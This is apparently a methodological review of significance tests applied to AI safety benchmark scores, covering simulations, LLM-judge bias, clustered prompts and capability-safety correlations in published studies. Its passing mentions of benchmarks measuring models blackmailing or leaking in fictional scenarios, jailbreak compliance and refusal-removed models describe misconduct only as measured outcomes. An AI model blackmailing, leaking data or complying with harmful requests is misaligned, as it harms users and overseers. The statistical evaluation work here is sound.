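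Their real data include the closest match to safety scores with a floor, a survey in which more than 9,000 drivers rated how often they made various mistakes, from 1 (never) to 6 (nearly all the time). Most drivers answered "never" to most questions. In samples of 200, Pearson's r varied 18% more than Spearman's coefficient on these items. Spearman's coefficient was also closer, on average, than the sample Pearson's r to the Pearson correlation among all the drivers.

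Confidence intervals could fail badly on the two most lopsided questions. About 91% of the drivers answered "never" to both. In small samples, the correlation often couldn't be calculated because everyone had given the same answer to a question. In samples of 1,000, r had a standard deviation of 0.071, while Fisher's method assumes at most 0.032. If r is roughly normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval would then cover the true correlation only about 60% of the time. This coverage is calculated from the standard deviation that de Winter and colleagues report. It doesn't give the error rate of a test of zero correlation, since the two answers may really be correlated.

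### What a transformation does to the question

In the example of five models, Pearson's correlation is 0.67 on the original scores and 0.08 after the rank-based normal transformation, and Spearman's correlation is exactly 0. The positive correlation comes entirely from the weakest model's score of 0.40, since safety falls as capability rises among the other four models. All three figures are correct. They differ because Pearson's r on the original scores depends on how far that score is below the others, while both rank-based methods use only the fact that it is the lowest.

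If capability and safety are independent, they remain independent after any transformation of each variable, so the null hypothesis of no correlation is true for both the raw scores and their ranks. Simulations with independent variables can therefore compare the error rates of Pearson and rank-based tests directly. If the variables are dependent, the null hypothesis can be true on one scale and false on the other.

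Suppose half of all models are weak and always score 0.80 on safety. Of the strong models, 90% score 0.85 and 10% score 0.35. Both groups average 0.80, so the Pearson correlation between capability group and safety is zero. Spearman's correlation is 0.78, because most strong models rank above every weak one. A rank-based test would usually detect this association even with 18 models, and a strong model is in fact usually safer than a weak one. But it would be wrong to conclude that strong models are safer on average, because the few very unsafe ones cancel the gain.

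## Simulations built on AI evaluation scores

The older simulations took their distributions from school tests, psychological scales and textbook formulas. Some recent studies simulate AI models' benchmark scores or resample real ones. The studies described here deal with averages and differences between averages. None simulates the Pearson test, so they add evidence only about the Welch test and its close relatives.

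### Arawjo's simulated and resampled scores

Arawjo ran simulations to choose the default methods for evalstats, a free Python package for analyzing AI evaluation results. The simulations focus on samples of up to 100 prompts. The synthetic data cover 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%, 14 distributions of continuous scores between 0 and 1, and 13 distributions of ratings from 1 to 5. The continuous distributions include flat, U-shaped and strongly skewed ones, as well as the two in which 70% of scores are at a limit. For comparisons of two models on the same prompts, Arawjo also varied the intraclass correlation from 0.01 to 0.95. This correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the prompt.

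For the real data, Arawjo drew small samples from large benchmarks and treated the average over the full benchmark as the true mean. The benchmarks include Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a responsible model should refuse, and SALAD-Bench, a broader safety benchmark. Each has answers from only one model, so it can be used to test an interval for one mean but not a comparison between models. BBQ, which measures social bias, has answers from several models. The published averages pool these benchmarks with tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge.

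### Single means and differences

The t-distribution gave very different results depending on what Arawjo used it for. These are the synthetic results for a 95% interval around one model's mean, and for a paired t-test, which takes the difference between two models' scores on each prompt and tests whether the average difference is zero:

| Scores | Interval coverage, average | Coverage at n = 15 | Coverage in worst setting | Paired test error rate, average | Error rate in worst setting |
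| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass or fail | 84% | 72% | 17% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Continuous | 91% | 88% | 38% | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 95% | 95% | 93% | 4.7% | 9.0% |

The pass-or-fail interval did better on real benchmarks, where its coverage averaged 92% and was 86% at 15 prompts. The paired test's error rate on these benchmarks was 4.2% for pass-or-fail scores and 4.7% for continuous scores.

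An interval for the difference between two models' failure rates is easier to get right than an interval for one model's rate. Suppose again that a model fails 2% of prompts. If a sample contains no failures, the interval for the model's failure rate shrinks to the single point 0 and misses the true 2%. If two such models answer the same prompts and neither fails, the interval for the difference also shrinks to 0, which is correct because their true failure rates are equal.

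Subtracting model B's score from model A's on each prompt also removes skewness if the two models have the same pass rate. A prompt that only A passes is then as likely as one that only B passes, so the differences of −1, 0 and +1 are symmetric around zero, however skewed each model's own scores are.

The paired test is conservative on pass-or-fail scores because it can reach significance only if the models disagree on at least four prompts. Four disagreements, all in the same direction, give a t just above the cutoff. The average error rate was therefore only 1.9% with 20 prompts, rising to 4.2% with 100.

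### Where the good result stops

All of this assumes that the true difference is zero and that both models have the same score distribution. Arawjo's synthetic null hypotheses give both models' scores the same shape. For the real data, Arawjo made the null hypothesis true by randomly swapping the two models' scores on each prompt, which makes the distribution of differences symmetric. Neither method produces score distributions with equal means but different shapes.

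The earlier example of the steady model and the all-or-nothing model is such a case, and pairing doesn't help there. When the all-or-nothing model scores 0 on every prompt, every difference equals the steady model's small positive score, so the paired test rejects, as the Welch test does. Both tests have a 36% error rate on 50 prompts.

Confidence intervals can also fail when the models differ, even for a method that rarely rejects a true null hypothesis. In one of Arawjo's settings, one model passes 98% of prompts and the other 90%, and the weaker model never passes a prompt that the stronger one fails. With 15 prompts, they agree on every prompt 29% of the time (0.92¹⁵). When they do, an interval built from the sample variance contains only zero. Across all of Arawjo's paired pass-or-fail settings, the percentile bootstrap rejected a true null hypothesis 2.3% of the time, but its intervals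 covered the true difference only 78% of the time.

### Which worst cases are noise

Simulation error doesn't explain the 17% coverage. Arawjo used 2,000 repetitions for single means, so the standard error of the coverage estimate is below one percentage point. A simple calculation also gives nearly the same number. With 10 prompts and a pass rate of 2%, 82% of samples contain no passes, and the interval can't cover the true rate in those samples, so coverage is at most 18%.

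The paired test's worst error rates are much weaker evidence, because each comes from only 300 repetitions. For continuous scores, 14 shapes, seven intraclass correlations and five sample sizes make 490 settings. If the true error rate were exactly 5% in all of them, the highest estimate would typically be about 9%, and it would reach 9.7% or more about a quarter of the time. The 9.7% in the table is therefore no evidence that any continuous shape raises the paired test's error rate above 5%.

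### What is missing for the Welch test

Arawjo calls unpaired comparisons uncommon in AI evaluation and did not validate intervals for them. Arawjo ran the Welch test only in the part of the study on AI judges, using the judges' scores with and without a correction for their errors. That part covers few of the 39 score shapes, so it doesn't show how the test behaves across all of them.

Older work in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, fills a little of this gap. Each observation in that work is a training run. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recommends the Welch test over Student's because two algorithms rarely have equal variances. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) then measured error rates for six tests, including Welch's, with equal group sizes and 1,000 repetitions per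 setting.

They found an error rate of about 7% for the tests of means when both groups were lognormal and one had twice the standard deviation of the other. This persisted beyond 50 runs per group. When one group was normal and the other was lognormal with twice the standard deviation, the rate was about 10%, even in their larger samples. The second comparison has equal means with different shapes, a case missing from Arawjo's null hypotheses. But its lognormal scores have no upper limit, so the 10% doesn't apply directly to a benchmark.

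### Intervals based on the central limit theorem

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that researchers with fewer than a few hundred prompts should stop using intervals based on the central limit theorem, usually the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. They drew 100 true pass rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 data sets for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 prompts. At 100 prompts, the 95% interval covered the true pass rate 92.5% of the time.

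Replacing 1.96 with the t cutoff would make little difference at that sample size, since the t cutoff is 1.98. The shortfall comes mostly from pass rates near 0 or 1. This also explains why Arawjo found slightly lower coverage, 91.4%, for the t interval at 100 prompts. Seven of Arawjo's 12 pass rates are within 0.1 of 0 or 1, compared with about a fifth of the rates that Bowyer and colleagues drew.

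For two models tested on separate prompts, they used the Welch test's standard error with a normal cutoff. Coverage was far below the target in small samples. The t-distribution improved coverage, but they dismiss its intervals as useless because some were more than 1 wide, and an interval from 0 to 1 would always contain the truth. That is true of a pass rate but not of a difference between two pass rates, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Very wide intervals are also to be expected with three prompts.

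Bowyer and colleagues say that tests and intervals are equally unreliable in small samples, since a test rejects exactly when the matching interval excludes zero. That equivalence is correct, but a test's Type I error rate depends only on the interval's coverage when the true difference is zero. In their main simulations, the two pass rates are drawn separately and so are almost never equal. When they set the rates equal in a paired comparison, the ordinary interval and their Bayesian alternative had very similar coverage. The ordinary interval's coverage became worse than the Bayesian one's as the rates moved apart. This agrees with Arawjo's results. The case against these intervals is strong for estimating how large a difference is, but much weaker for testing only whether two models differ when both are run on equal numbers of prompts.

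### Failure rates down to 0.3%

Safety researchers often care about failure rates below 2%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) studies failure rates of 8%, 2.5%, 1% and 0.3% in red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave. The simulations use a one-sided z-test of two proportions, which pools the two variances as Student's test does but takes its cutoff from the normal distribution.

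Kaur calculated the power to detect a halving of the failure rate, with 8,000 repetitions per setting. When the rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the power is:

| Benchmark | Prompts per model | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (a subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 0.3% to 0.15% would take about 12,300. These figures concern only sample size, not what each benchmark measures. XSTest's 250 safe prompts, for example, measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

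Kaur reports no Type I error rates, but they can be calculated from the binomial distribution. With 520 prompts per model and a true failure rate of 0.3% for both, the z-test rejects about 4.5% of the time and a two-sided Welch test about 3.2%. If one model's true rate is half the other's, the z-test detects the difference about 10% of the time. So with equal numbers of prompts, the tests produce few false positives at these failure rates, but they usually miss a twofold difference.

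A benchmark too small to compare two models may still usefully limit how high one model's failure rate could be. Kaur points out that if a model has no failures on 520 independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%.

### Shared prompts make the Welch test conservative

The errors described so far come from the shape of the score distribution. Dependence between observations causes other errors, which would remain even if the scores were normally distributed.

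Suppose two models answer the same n prompts, their scores have the same variance σ², and the correlation between their scores across prompts is ρ. The variance of the difference between their means is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

The Welch test leaves out the factor (1−ρ). In large samples this has the following effect, with power calculated for a real difference that a paired test would detect 80% of the time:

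| Correlation between models | Welch error rate | Welch power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 7.4% | 84% |
| 0 | 5.0% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 1.9% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 51% |
| 0.75 | below 0.1% | 13% |

The correlation is usually positive, but it could be negative if two models had opposite weaknesses, and the Welch test would then be liberal.

Arawjo included an interval for pass-or-fail scores that ignores the pairing. The corresponding test had an error rate of 1.1%. The rate is this low partly because there were few disagreements, which also lowered the paired t-test's error rate to 2.8%.

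### Repeated runs and related prompts make it liberal

Researchers often run each prompt several times, or write many variants of one prompt. Responses within such a cluster resemble each other, so 500 responses may carry no more information than 150 independent ones. If each cluster has m responses with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of a model's mean is larger than the usual formula says by a factor called the design effect:

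$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

A Welch test that counts every response as independent underestimates its standard error by the square root of this factor. If the two models answered separate sets of prompts, its long-run error rates are:

| Cluster | Correlation | Design effect | Welch error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 variants of one prompt | 0.1 | 1.9 | 16% |
| 25 variants of one prompt | 0.1 | 3.4 | 29% |
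| 5 runs of one prompt | 0.75 | 4.0 | 33% |

Kaur uses the first two design effects as examples. The correlation of 0.75 in the last row is about the median Arawjo measured for individual items on real benchmarks. Adding more clusters of the same size doesn't lower these error rates, because the design effect stays the same.

Readers can't always make the correction from published figures. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, where Anthropic reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all. In the card, it notes that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses, but it doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response.

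When both models answer the same prompts several times, pairing lowers the error rate and clustering raises it. Suppose half the variance in scores comes from prompts that are hard for both models, a quarter from prompts that are hard for only one, and a quarter from random variation between runs. With one run per prompt, the true variance of the difference is half what the Welch test assumes, and the error rate is 0.6%. With five runs counted as separate observations, the true variance is 1.5 times what the test assumes, and the error rate is 11%. Averaging each model's runs on a prompt before testing corrects for clustering, and testing the differences between those averages corrects for pairing.

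Related prompts are harder to deal with, because a researcher has to decide which ones belong together. Evan Miller's 2024 paper on error bars for evaluations recommends clustered standard errors, as Bowyer and colleagues describe. These add the products of deviations for all pairs of responses within a cluster to the usual variance:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{\text{clusters}}\;\sum_{i\neq j}(y_i-\bar{y})(y_j-\bar{y})$$

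Here N is the total number of responses. If responses in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals built from this standard error still covered the true mean too rarely when there was little data. A Bayesian method reached the right coverage, but it had the advantage of using the same kind of model that generated the data.

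### A biased judge can create a difference

Many safety benchmarks use a language model to score the responses. If that judge favors the style of one of the two models being compared, their average scores will differ even if humans would rate them equally. The Welch test may then have exactly its nominal error rate on the judge's scores and still lead to the wrong conclusion about safety.

Researchers usually check a judge by measuring its agreement with human raters. Arawjo shows that false positives can occur despite high agreement and can even be more common when agreement is higher. On simulated ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often described as almost perfect. The false positive rate returned to the nominal level only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass-or-fail scores, higher agreement reduced false positives,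 but the rate was still about 37% in one setting with an agreement of 0.81 (Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance).

Random errors by the judge explain this, because they lower agreement and also hide the bias. Suppose a judge scores one model 0.3 standard deviations too high, and each model answers 200 separate prompts. If humans would give both models the same average score, the Welch test on the judge's scores rejects this often:

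| Judge's random error (in standard deviations of human scores) | Correlation with human scores | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.99 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 16% |

The false positive rate rises with the number of prompts. With the most consistent judge, it is 32% at 50 prompts per model and almost 100% at 800. A larger sample reduces errors caused by skewness, but it makes the judge's bias more likely to produce a significant result.

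Arawjo had six language models score 860 real essays by students learning English, then averaged the models' scores. Trained human raters had given essays on the four topics nearly the same average scores (p = 0.47 for a difference). The agreement between the models' averaged scores and the human scores was 0.66, which researchers conventionally call substantial. But a rank-based test on the models' scores found a difference between topics (p = 0.00019), mainly because the models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

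### The Welch test with a correction for judge error

The correction Arawjo uses is called prediction-powered inference. Humans score a random subset of the responses, and the judge scores all of them. Each model's corrected mean is

$$\bar{h}_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda\left(\bar{j}_{\text{unlabeled}} - \bar{j}_{\text{labeled}}\right)$$

where h stands for human scores and j for the judge's. A bias that affects all of a model's responses equally appears in both judge averages and cancels. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the data set it closer to 1 when the judge predicts human scores well. In the essay example, the corrected test gave p = 0.31.

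These are the error rates of the Welch test with and without the correction, from 200 repetitions per setting:

| Judge and choice of human-scored responses | Uncorrected, average | Corrected, average | Corrected, worst setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated judge, random choice | 15.3% | 4.8% | 11.0% |
| Simulated judge, non-random choice | 15.3% | 6.3% | 21.0% |
| Real judges, random choice | 57.1% | 5.8% | 11.5% |

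The worst rate, 11.0%, is the highest from 2,046 settings, and a test with a true error rate of exactly 5% would produce a maximum of about that size by chance. The 21.0% is far too high to be noise, so the correction depends on choosing the responses at random. The 57.1% overstates the usual risk because Arawjo deliberately scored the two groups with different judges, so any disagreement between the judges looked like a difference between the groups.

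These results are encouraging for the Welch test, but they come from mild conditions. The simulated scores were either continuous or ratings from 1 to 5, and each type mostly had a single shape. The continuous scores had a standard deviation of 0.12, which matches one of Arawjo's moderately skewed shapes. That shape has an absolute skewness of about 0.8, compared with 6.9 for pass-or-fail scores with a 2% failure rate. Arawjo also did not vary the balance between the two groups in these runs. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the Welch test performs when failures are rare and the groups have unequal numbers of prompts, the combination that gave it a theoretical error rate of 36%.

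## Published safety studies that use these tests

Published safety studies show how researchers apply the tests, and whether a result holds when someone adds models or analyzes the same scores another way. They can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows whether the null hypothesis is true for real models. Many of the correlations use fewer than 20 models, often several from the same developer. The small samples and shared developers cause more problems than the shape of the score distributions.

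### Comparisons of means

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign*, studied language models that companies build for their own country's language and culture. They tested ten models on quizzes about the culture of six countries, each in the local language. The scores measure quiz accuracy rather than safety, but they are bounded, as safety scores are. The two groups differ greatly in size, with 10 scores from models' home quizzes and 50 from foreign ones.

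The home scores average 77.3% and the foreign ones 65.0%. A Welch test on the published accuracies gives t = 1.72 with 13.6 degrees of freedom, so p = 0.108. The degrees of freedom are low because the ten home scores contribute 81% of the squared standard error. Student's test gives t = 1.62 with 58 degrees of freedom and almost the same p-value, 0.11.

Neither test accounts for each model having taken all six quizzes. The models averaged 93% on the English quiz and 48% on the Thai one, and this difference in difficulty inflates the standard error. A regression that gives each model and each quiz its own average puts the home advantage at 10 points, with p of about 0.001. That p-value is probably too low, since the regression treats the 60 scores as independent once those averages are removed. Using one number per model, its home score minus the score predicted from its other results and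 the quiz's difficulty, gives p of about 0.04. So the Welch test probably missed a real difference, for the same reason that it is conservative when two models answer the same prompts.

In the safety part of their study, Chae and colleagues combined 10 harmful requests with 75 jailbreak templates, which gave 750 responses per model. Llama3-8B complied in 15.6% of them, and the models from smaller companies complied in 32% to 74%. If responses to the same request have a correlation of 0.1, the 750 responses carry about as much information as 90 independent ones. A difference between 15.6% and 32% would still be significant (p of about 0.008), but ten requests give only weak support for a claim about harmful requests in general.

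In other comparisons, each observation is a whole model. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 245 tasks in which an attacker interferes with the model's tools. The attacks succeeded 37.8% of the time on average against the four open-source models and 40.8% against the nine proprietary ones. The paper reports p = 0.40 from a two-sample t-test. Student's test on the published rates gives the same value, and the Welch test gives 0.41.

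Zong and colleagues take this to confirm that there is no systematic difference, but the 95% interval runs from proprietary models being 5 points less vulnerable to 11 points more vulnerable. With four models against nine, a t-test needs a true difference of about 11 points to reach 80% power. The test may well be calibrated on averages like these, which lie between 30% and 48%, but it can't show that the two groups are equally safe.

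*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) had a better design for comparing means. It presented 22 medical situations to five models twice, once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's, and scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how much necessary help it left out. An independent AI judge scored the answers to patients 0.22 points worse on average (95% interval 0.10 to 0.36, p = 0.0014). The answers to patients scored worse in 18 of the 22 pairs. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time, whatever the distribution of the scores, so the result doesn't depend on a normal approximation. It applies only to situations that Gringras wrote to set caution against helpfulness.

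### The correlation between capability and safety

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with general capability, because they worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They correlated each safety benchmark with a general capability score across 26 chat models. The score was the weighted sum of 12 capability benchmarks that captures the most variation between models. They used Spearman's coefficient, so the Pearson test's problems with extreme values matter less for their results than for some later ones.

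Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.40 low. With 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so the correlations they call low are roughly the ones that would not be significant. A 95% confidence interval around an observed 0.40 runs from about 0.01 to 0.68. The average correlation between two of their capability benchmarks was 0.675, so a benchmark just under the threshold could be almost unrelated to capability, or as closely related to it as one capability benchmark is to another.

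A claim that capable models tend to be less safe, or that a benchmark measures capability, is meant to hold for next year's models too. The panel is therefore a sample, and significance tests are relevant. For a ranking of current products, one could fairly argue that the tests are unnecessary if the panel contains all the models anyone cares about, since the correlation is then a fact about those models.

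### Correlations that changed as the panel grew

Wang and colleagues kept adding models to their audit of agent-safety benchmarks, so their results show whether early correlations lasted. The larger panels in this table include the models from the smaller ones:

| Spearman correlation between | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizing harmless agent behavior and refusing harmful tasks | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) |
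| Recognizing harmless agent behavior and a knowledge test (MMLU) | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20 models) |
| Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Capability and resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

Chance is enough to explain the first change. A quarter of the random seven-model groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value, and seven pairs of independent, normally distributed numbers reach a Pearson correlation that large just as often. The apparent trade-off at seven models was not statistically significant, so a calibrated test would have been enough to prevent the mistake.

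A significance test would not have cast doubt on the knowledge correlation. If there were no true correlation, a sample of nine models would show one of 0.85 or more, in either direction, only about 0.4% of the time. Either the result was a rare accident or the first nine models were unrepresentative, which cannot be determined from a p-value.

The correlation of −0.44 across 21 models would also have passed a 5% test, with p just under 0.05. When Wang and colleagues added six models, those six had a correlation of +0.54 among themselves, and the next 13 had one of +0.01. These results show that 21 models can settle little, but they don't prove that the original result was a false positive, because the 95% interval for the change in correlation runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero.

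They also calculated that, with 18 models, a true correlation has to be about 0.62 for a test at the 5% level to detect it 80% of the time. The test would detect a true correlation of 0.4 only about 35% of the time.

Ceiling effects added to the instability. Refusal on the one jailbreak that 11 of 22 models always refused had a correlation of 0.50 with refusal of harmful agent tasks, after adjusting for capability. Averaging over three jailbreaks raised the correlation to 0.72.

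### Results close to the threshold

Three studies report correlations that are significant or not depending on the method:

| Study | Models | One analysis | Another analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zong and colleagues | 13 | Pearson −0.57, p = 0.041 | Spearman −0.51, p ≈ 0.07 |
| Messenger | 14 | Pearson −0.55, p = 0.043 | Spearman −0.42, p = 0.13 |
| Jin and colleagues | 12 | Bootstrap interval 0.02 to 0.88 | Permutation test, p = 0.062 |

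Zong and colleagues correlated the share of tasks a model completed with the share of attacks it withstood, and they describe the result as a clear trade-off. The Spearman figures in the table were calculated from their published rates. The difference between the p-values, 0.041 and 0.07, is small and doesn't mean that either test went wrong. But the result depends heavily on o4-mini, which completed the most tasks and was the most vulnerable. Without it, r is −0.47 and p is about 0.12.

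The size of the correlation is even less certain than its existence. The usual 95% interval runs from −0.85 to −0.03. With 13 models, a correlation is significant only if its absolute value exceeds 0.55, so if the true correlation were −0.3, every significant negative estimate would be at least 1.8 times the true size. Even a perfectly calibrated test leads to exaggerated estimates when power is low and researchers emphasize significant results.

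Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested whether a model's internal activity predicts its behavior. Messenger measured how far apart each model's activations were for harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations, and compared this separation with the share of 20 harmful requests that the model obeyed. As expected, models with less separation obeyed more often.

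The model with by far the largest separation, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, strengthens the Pearson correlation. Its separation of 8.37 is above the upper end of its 95% bootstrap interval, 7.95, and Messenger acknowledges that the method overestimates such values. Without this model, r weakens to −0.47 and p rises to about 0.10. The Spearman correlation depends less on this extreme value.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured 12 models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry and biology and their resistance to repeated attempts to extract it. The rank correlation between knowledge and defense was 0.557. Its bootstrap interval excludes zero, but the permutation test does not reject the null hypothesis.

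The bootstrap redraws 12 models with replacement and, unlike the permutation test, keeps each model's two scores together. With so few models, a redrawn sample contains fewer than eight different models on average, so the ends of the interval are unreliable. Jin and colleagues sensibly treat neither result as confirmation.

They also found a far stronger correlation, −0.855 (p = 0.0007), between defense and expected harm. They explain that the correlation is partly built in, because both scores count an empty response as safe. Three Claude models returned empty responses in 68% to 79% of the turns in the defense test. A small p-value shows that two scores are related, but not that they measure different things.

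### Correlations reported without a test

*PropensityBench* reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general ability without a significance test. Omitting the test avoids a false rejection, but readers may take the small correlation as evidence that the two are unrelated. With a panel of 12 models, for example, the 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.10 would run from about −0.50 to 0.64.

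The same problem arises in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), in which Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested eight AI agents that operate phones. They put each agent in situations where the next tap could be harmful, such as an unwanted payment screen, and recorded whether it acted safely, acted unsafely or did nothing relevant. The agents' general ability correlated at 0.906 with doing something relevant, and at 0.239 with choosing the safe action when they did. They conclude that general ability doesn't predict safe choices.

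Eight models are too few to support that conclusion. The confidence interval around the correlation of 0.239 runs from about −0.56 to 0.81. The estimate also depends heavily on one agent, AutoGLM 9B, which had the lowest general ability but chose safely in 67% of the cases where it did something relevant. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.71 (p ≈ 0.07). AutoGLM did something relevant in only 28.5% of the cases, so its safety score is based on the fewest decisions, and perhaps the easiest ones.

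The correlation of 0.906 is more robust. It drops to 0.79 without AutoGLM but stays significant (p ≈ 0.035). This supports Tang and colleagues' more useful finding, that an agent can look harmless because it can't operate the phone.

A test on a very small panel of models can be almost useless. Gringras planned in advance to test whether models with more safety training withhold more from patients than from doctors, but could include only five models. The correlation was 0.10. With five models and no ties, a two-sided Spearman test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis only if the two rankings match perfectly or are exact opposites. Gringras describes the test as underpowered and doesn't treat the result as evidence of no relationship.

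### Models from the same family are not independent

Developers often release several models built from similar data and methods, or derive one model from another. For example, *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from four families, and nine of Messenger's 14 models derive from Llama 3. The Pearson test counts each of these models as a separate observation.

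In the extreme case, the 20 models are five sets of four near-copies. The correlation then varies as much as one computed from five models, but the test uses the cutoff for 20, which is 0.44. The correlation between five independent pairs of normal values exceeds that cutoff 45% of the time, so that is the error rate of a nominal 5% test. With eight near-copies in each set, there are 40 models, the cutoff falls to 0.31 and the error rate rises to 61%.

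Real relatives are less alike. Suppose each developer has m models, any two of which have a correlation of ρ_x in capability and ρ_y in safety, while capability and safety are unrelated. The correlation r is essentially a sum of products of capability and safety. The products for two related models have a covariance of ρ_xρ_y, and each model has m−1 relatives. With many developers, the variance of r is therefore larger than the test assumes by a factor of

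$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_y$$

With four models per developer, this gives the following error rates:

| Similarity in capability | Similarity in safety | Variance factor | Error rate of a 5% test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.20 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.43 | 29% |

The factor depends on the product of the two similarities, so related models don't raise the error rate if they resemble each other in only one respect. Models from one developer that are equally cautious but range from very weak to very strong add nearly as much information as unrelated models would. By contrast, in a comparison of means with clustered prompts, similarity in the score alone is enough to raise the error rate.

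Wang and colleagues compared the safety of models from seven developers, each with at least three models, after adjusting for capability. The developer accounted for 34% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% in resisting jailbreaks. Both percentages allow for differences that would arise by chance. When Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time, the first figure stayed between 27% and 39%, and the second between 41% and 69%. Models from the same developer therefore resemble each other quite strongly in safety, although the cause could be a kind of capability that the two knowledge tests don't measure.

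Accounting for the dependence between models from the same developer can change a result a lot. If the 19 models are treated as independent, the correlation of 0.72 between refusing harmful agent tasks and resisting jailbreaks has a p-value of 0.0005 and an ordinary 95% interval of about 0.39 to 0.89. When Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers instead of models, the interval widened to 0.17 to 0.97. This wider interval is still only approximate because it is based on eight developers.

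Related models can hide a real correlation as well as create a false one. Averaging the models of each developer in Zong and colleagues' panel leaves eight points and strengthens the correlation between completing tasks and withstanding attacks from −0.57 to −0.81 (p ≈ 0.015). The four OpenAI models had weakened it, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o completed few tasks and were still fairly vulnerable. The apparent trade-off is therefore not simply the result of counting one developer several times. However, choosing this analysis after seeing the data would be a poor way to confirm the trade-off.

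The contrast is even larger for the knowledge and defense scores in FUSE. When knowledge is measured as the average of a model's biology and chemistry scores, defense never falls as knowledge rises within the GPT, Claude or DeepSeek family. The correlation across all 12 models is only 0.557 because the families start from different levels. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a higher knowledge score than every Claude model but a lower defense score than all of them. The pattern within families doesn't show that knowledge improves defense, since newer models tend to score higher on both and the two may simply have improved over the same years.

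Biologists have the same problem when they compare species. Joseph Felsenstein pointed out in 1985 that related species are not independent observations, because they inherit traits from common ancestors. His solution was to compare differences between relatives. Messenger's panel contains five pairs that allow a simple version of this, each made up of an instruction-tuned model and a relative with its safety training removed or never added:

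| Model and relative | Separation | Harmful requests obeyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B, refusals removed | 4.66 → 4.54 | 5% → 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 5.67 → 3.33 | 57% → 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrained without restrictions | 5.67 → 5.45 | 57% → 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 5.67 → 0.69 | 57% → 75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base version | 8.37 → 0.48 | 30% → 88% |

Separation falls and compliance rises in all five pairs, which is consistent with the negative correlation across the whole panel. But the size of one change is not a good predictor of the size of the other, and the largest rise in compliance comes with the smallest fall in separation. Three of the pairs share the same Llama model, so the pairs are not fully independent either. A complete version of Felsenstein's method requires a family tree, which would be hard to draw for models whose developers don't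 disclose what they trained on.

### Many correlations in one study

A study that compares k scores produces k(k−1)/2 correlations, so nine scores give 36. If all nine were unrelated, a calibrated 5% test would give 1.8 significant correlations on average, and at least one about 84% of the time. The largest of the 36 would typically be around 0.55 with 18 models and around 0.84 with seven, so a large table from a small panel will usually contain a strong correlation even when none of the scores are related.

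Jin and colleagues tested the three pairwise correlations among knowledge, defense and the severity of harmful answers. They report that none is significant after correction for multiple tests. The simplest such correction, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which raises their smallest from 0.062 to 0.19.

Correcting for multiple tests is harder when researchers try several versions of one analysis. Messenger reports two versions of the separation measure, one for harmful content and one that takes the lowest of three separations, each with both correlation coefficients. The four p-values are 0.043, 0.065, 0.13 and 0.34. Multiplying the smallest p-value by four overcorrects because the analyses overlap, but 0.043 on its own overstates the evidence.

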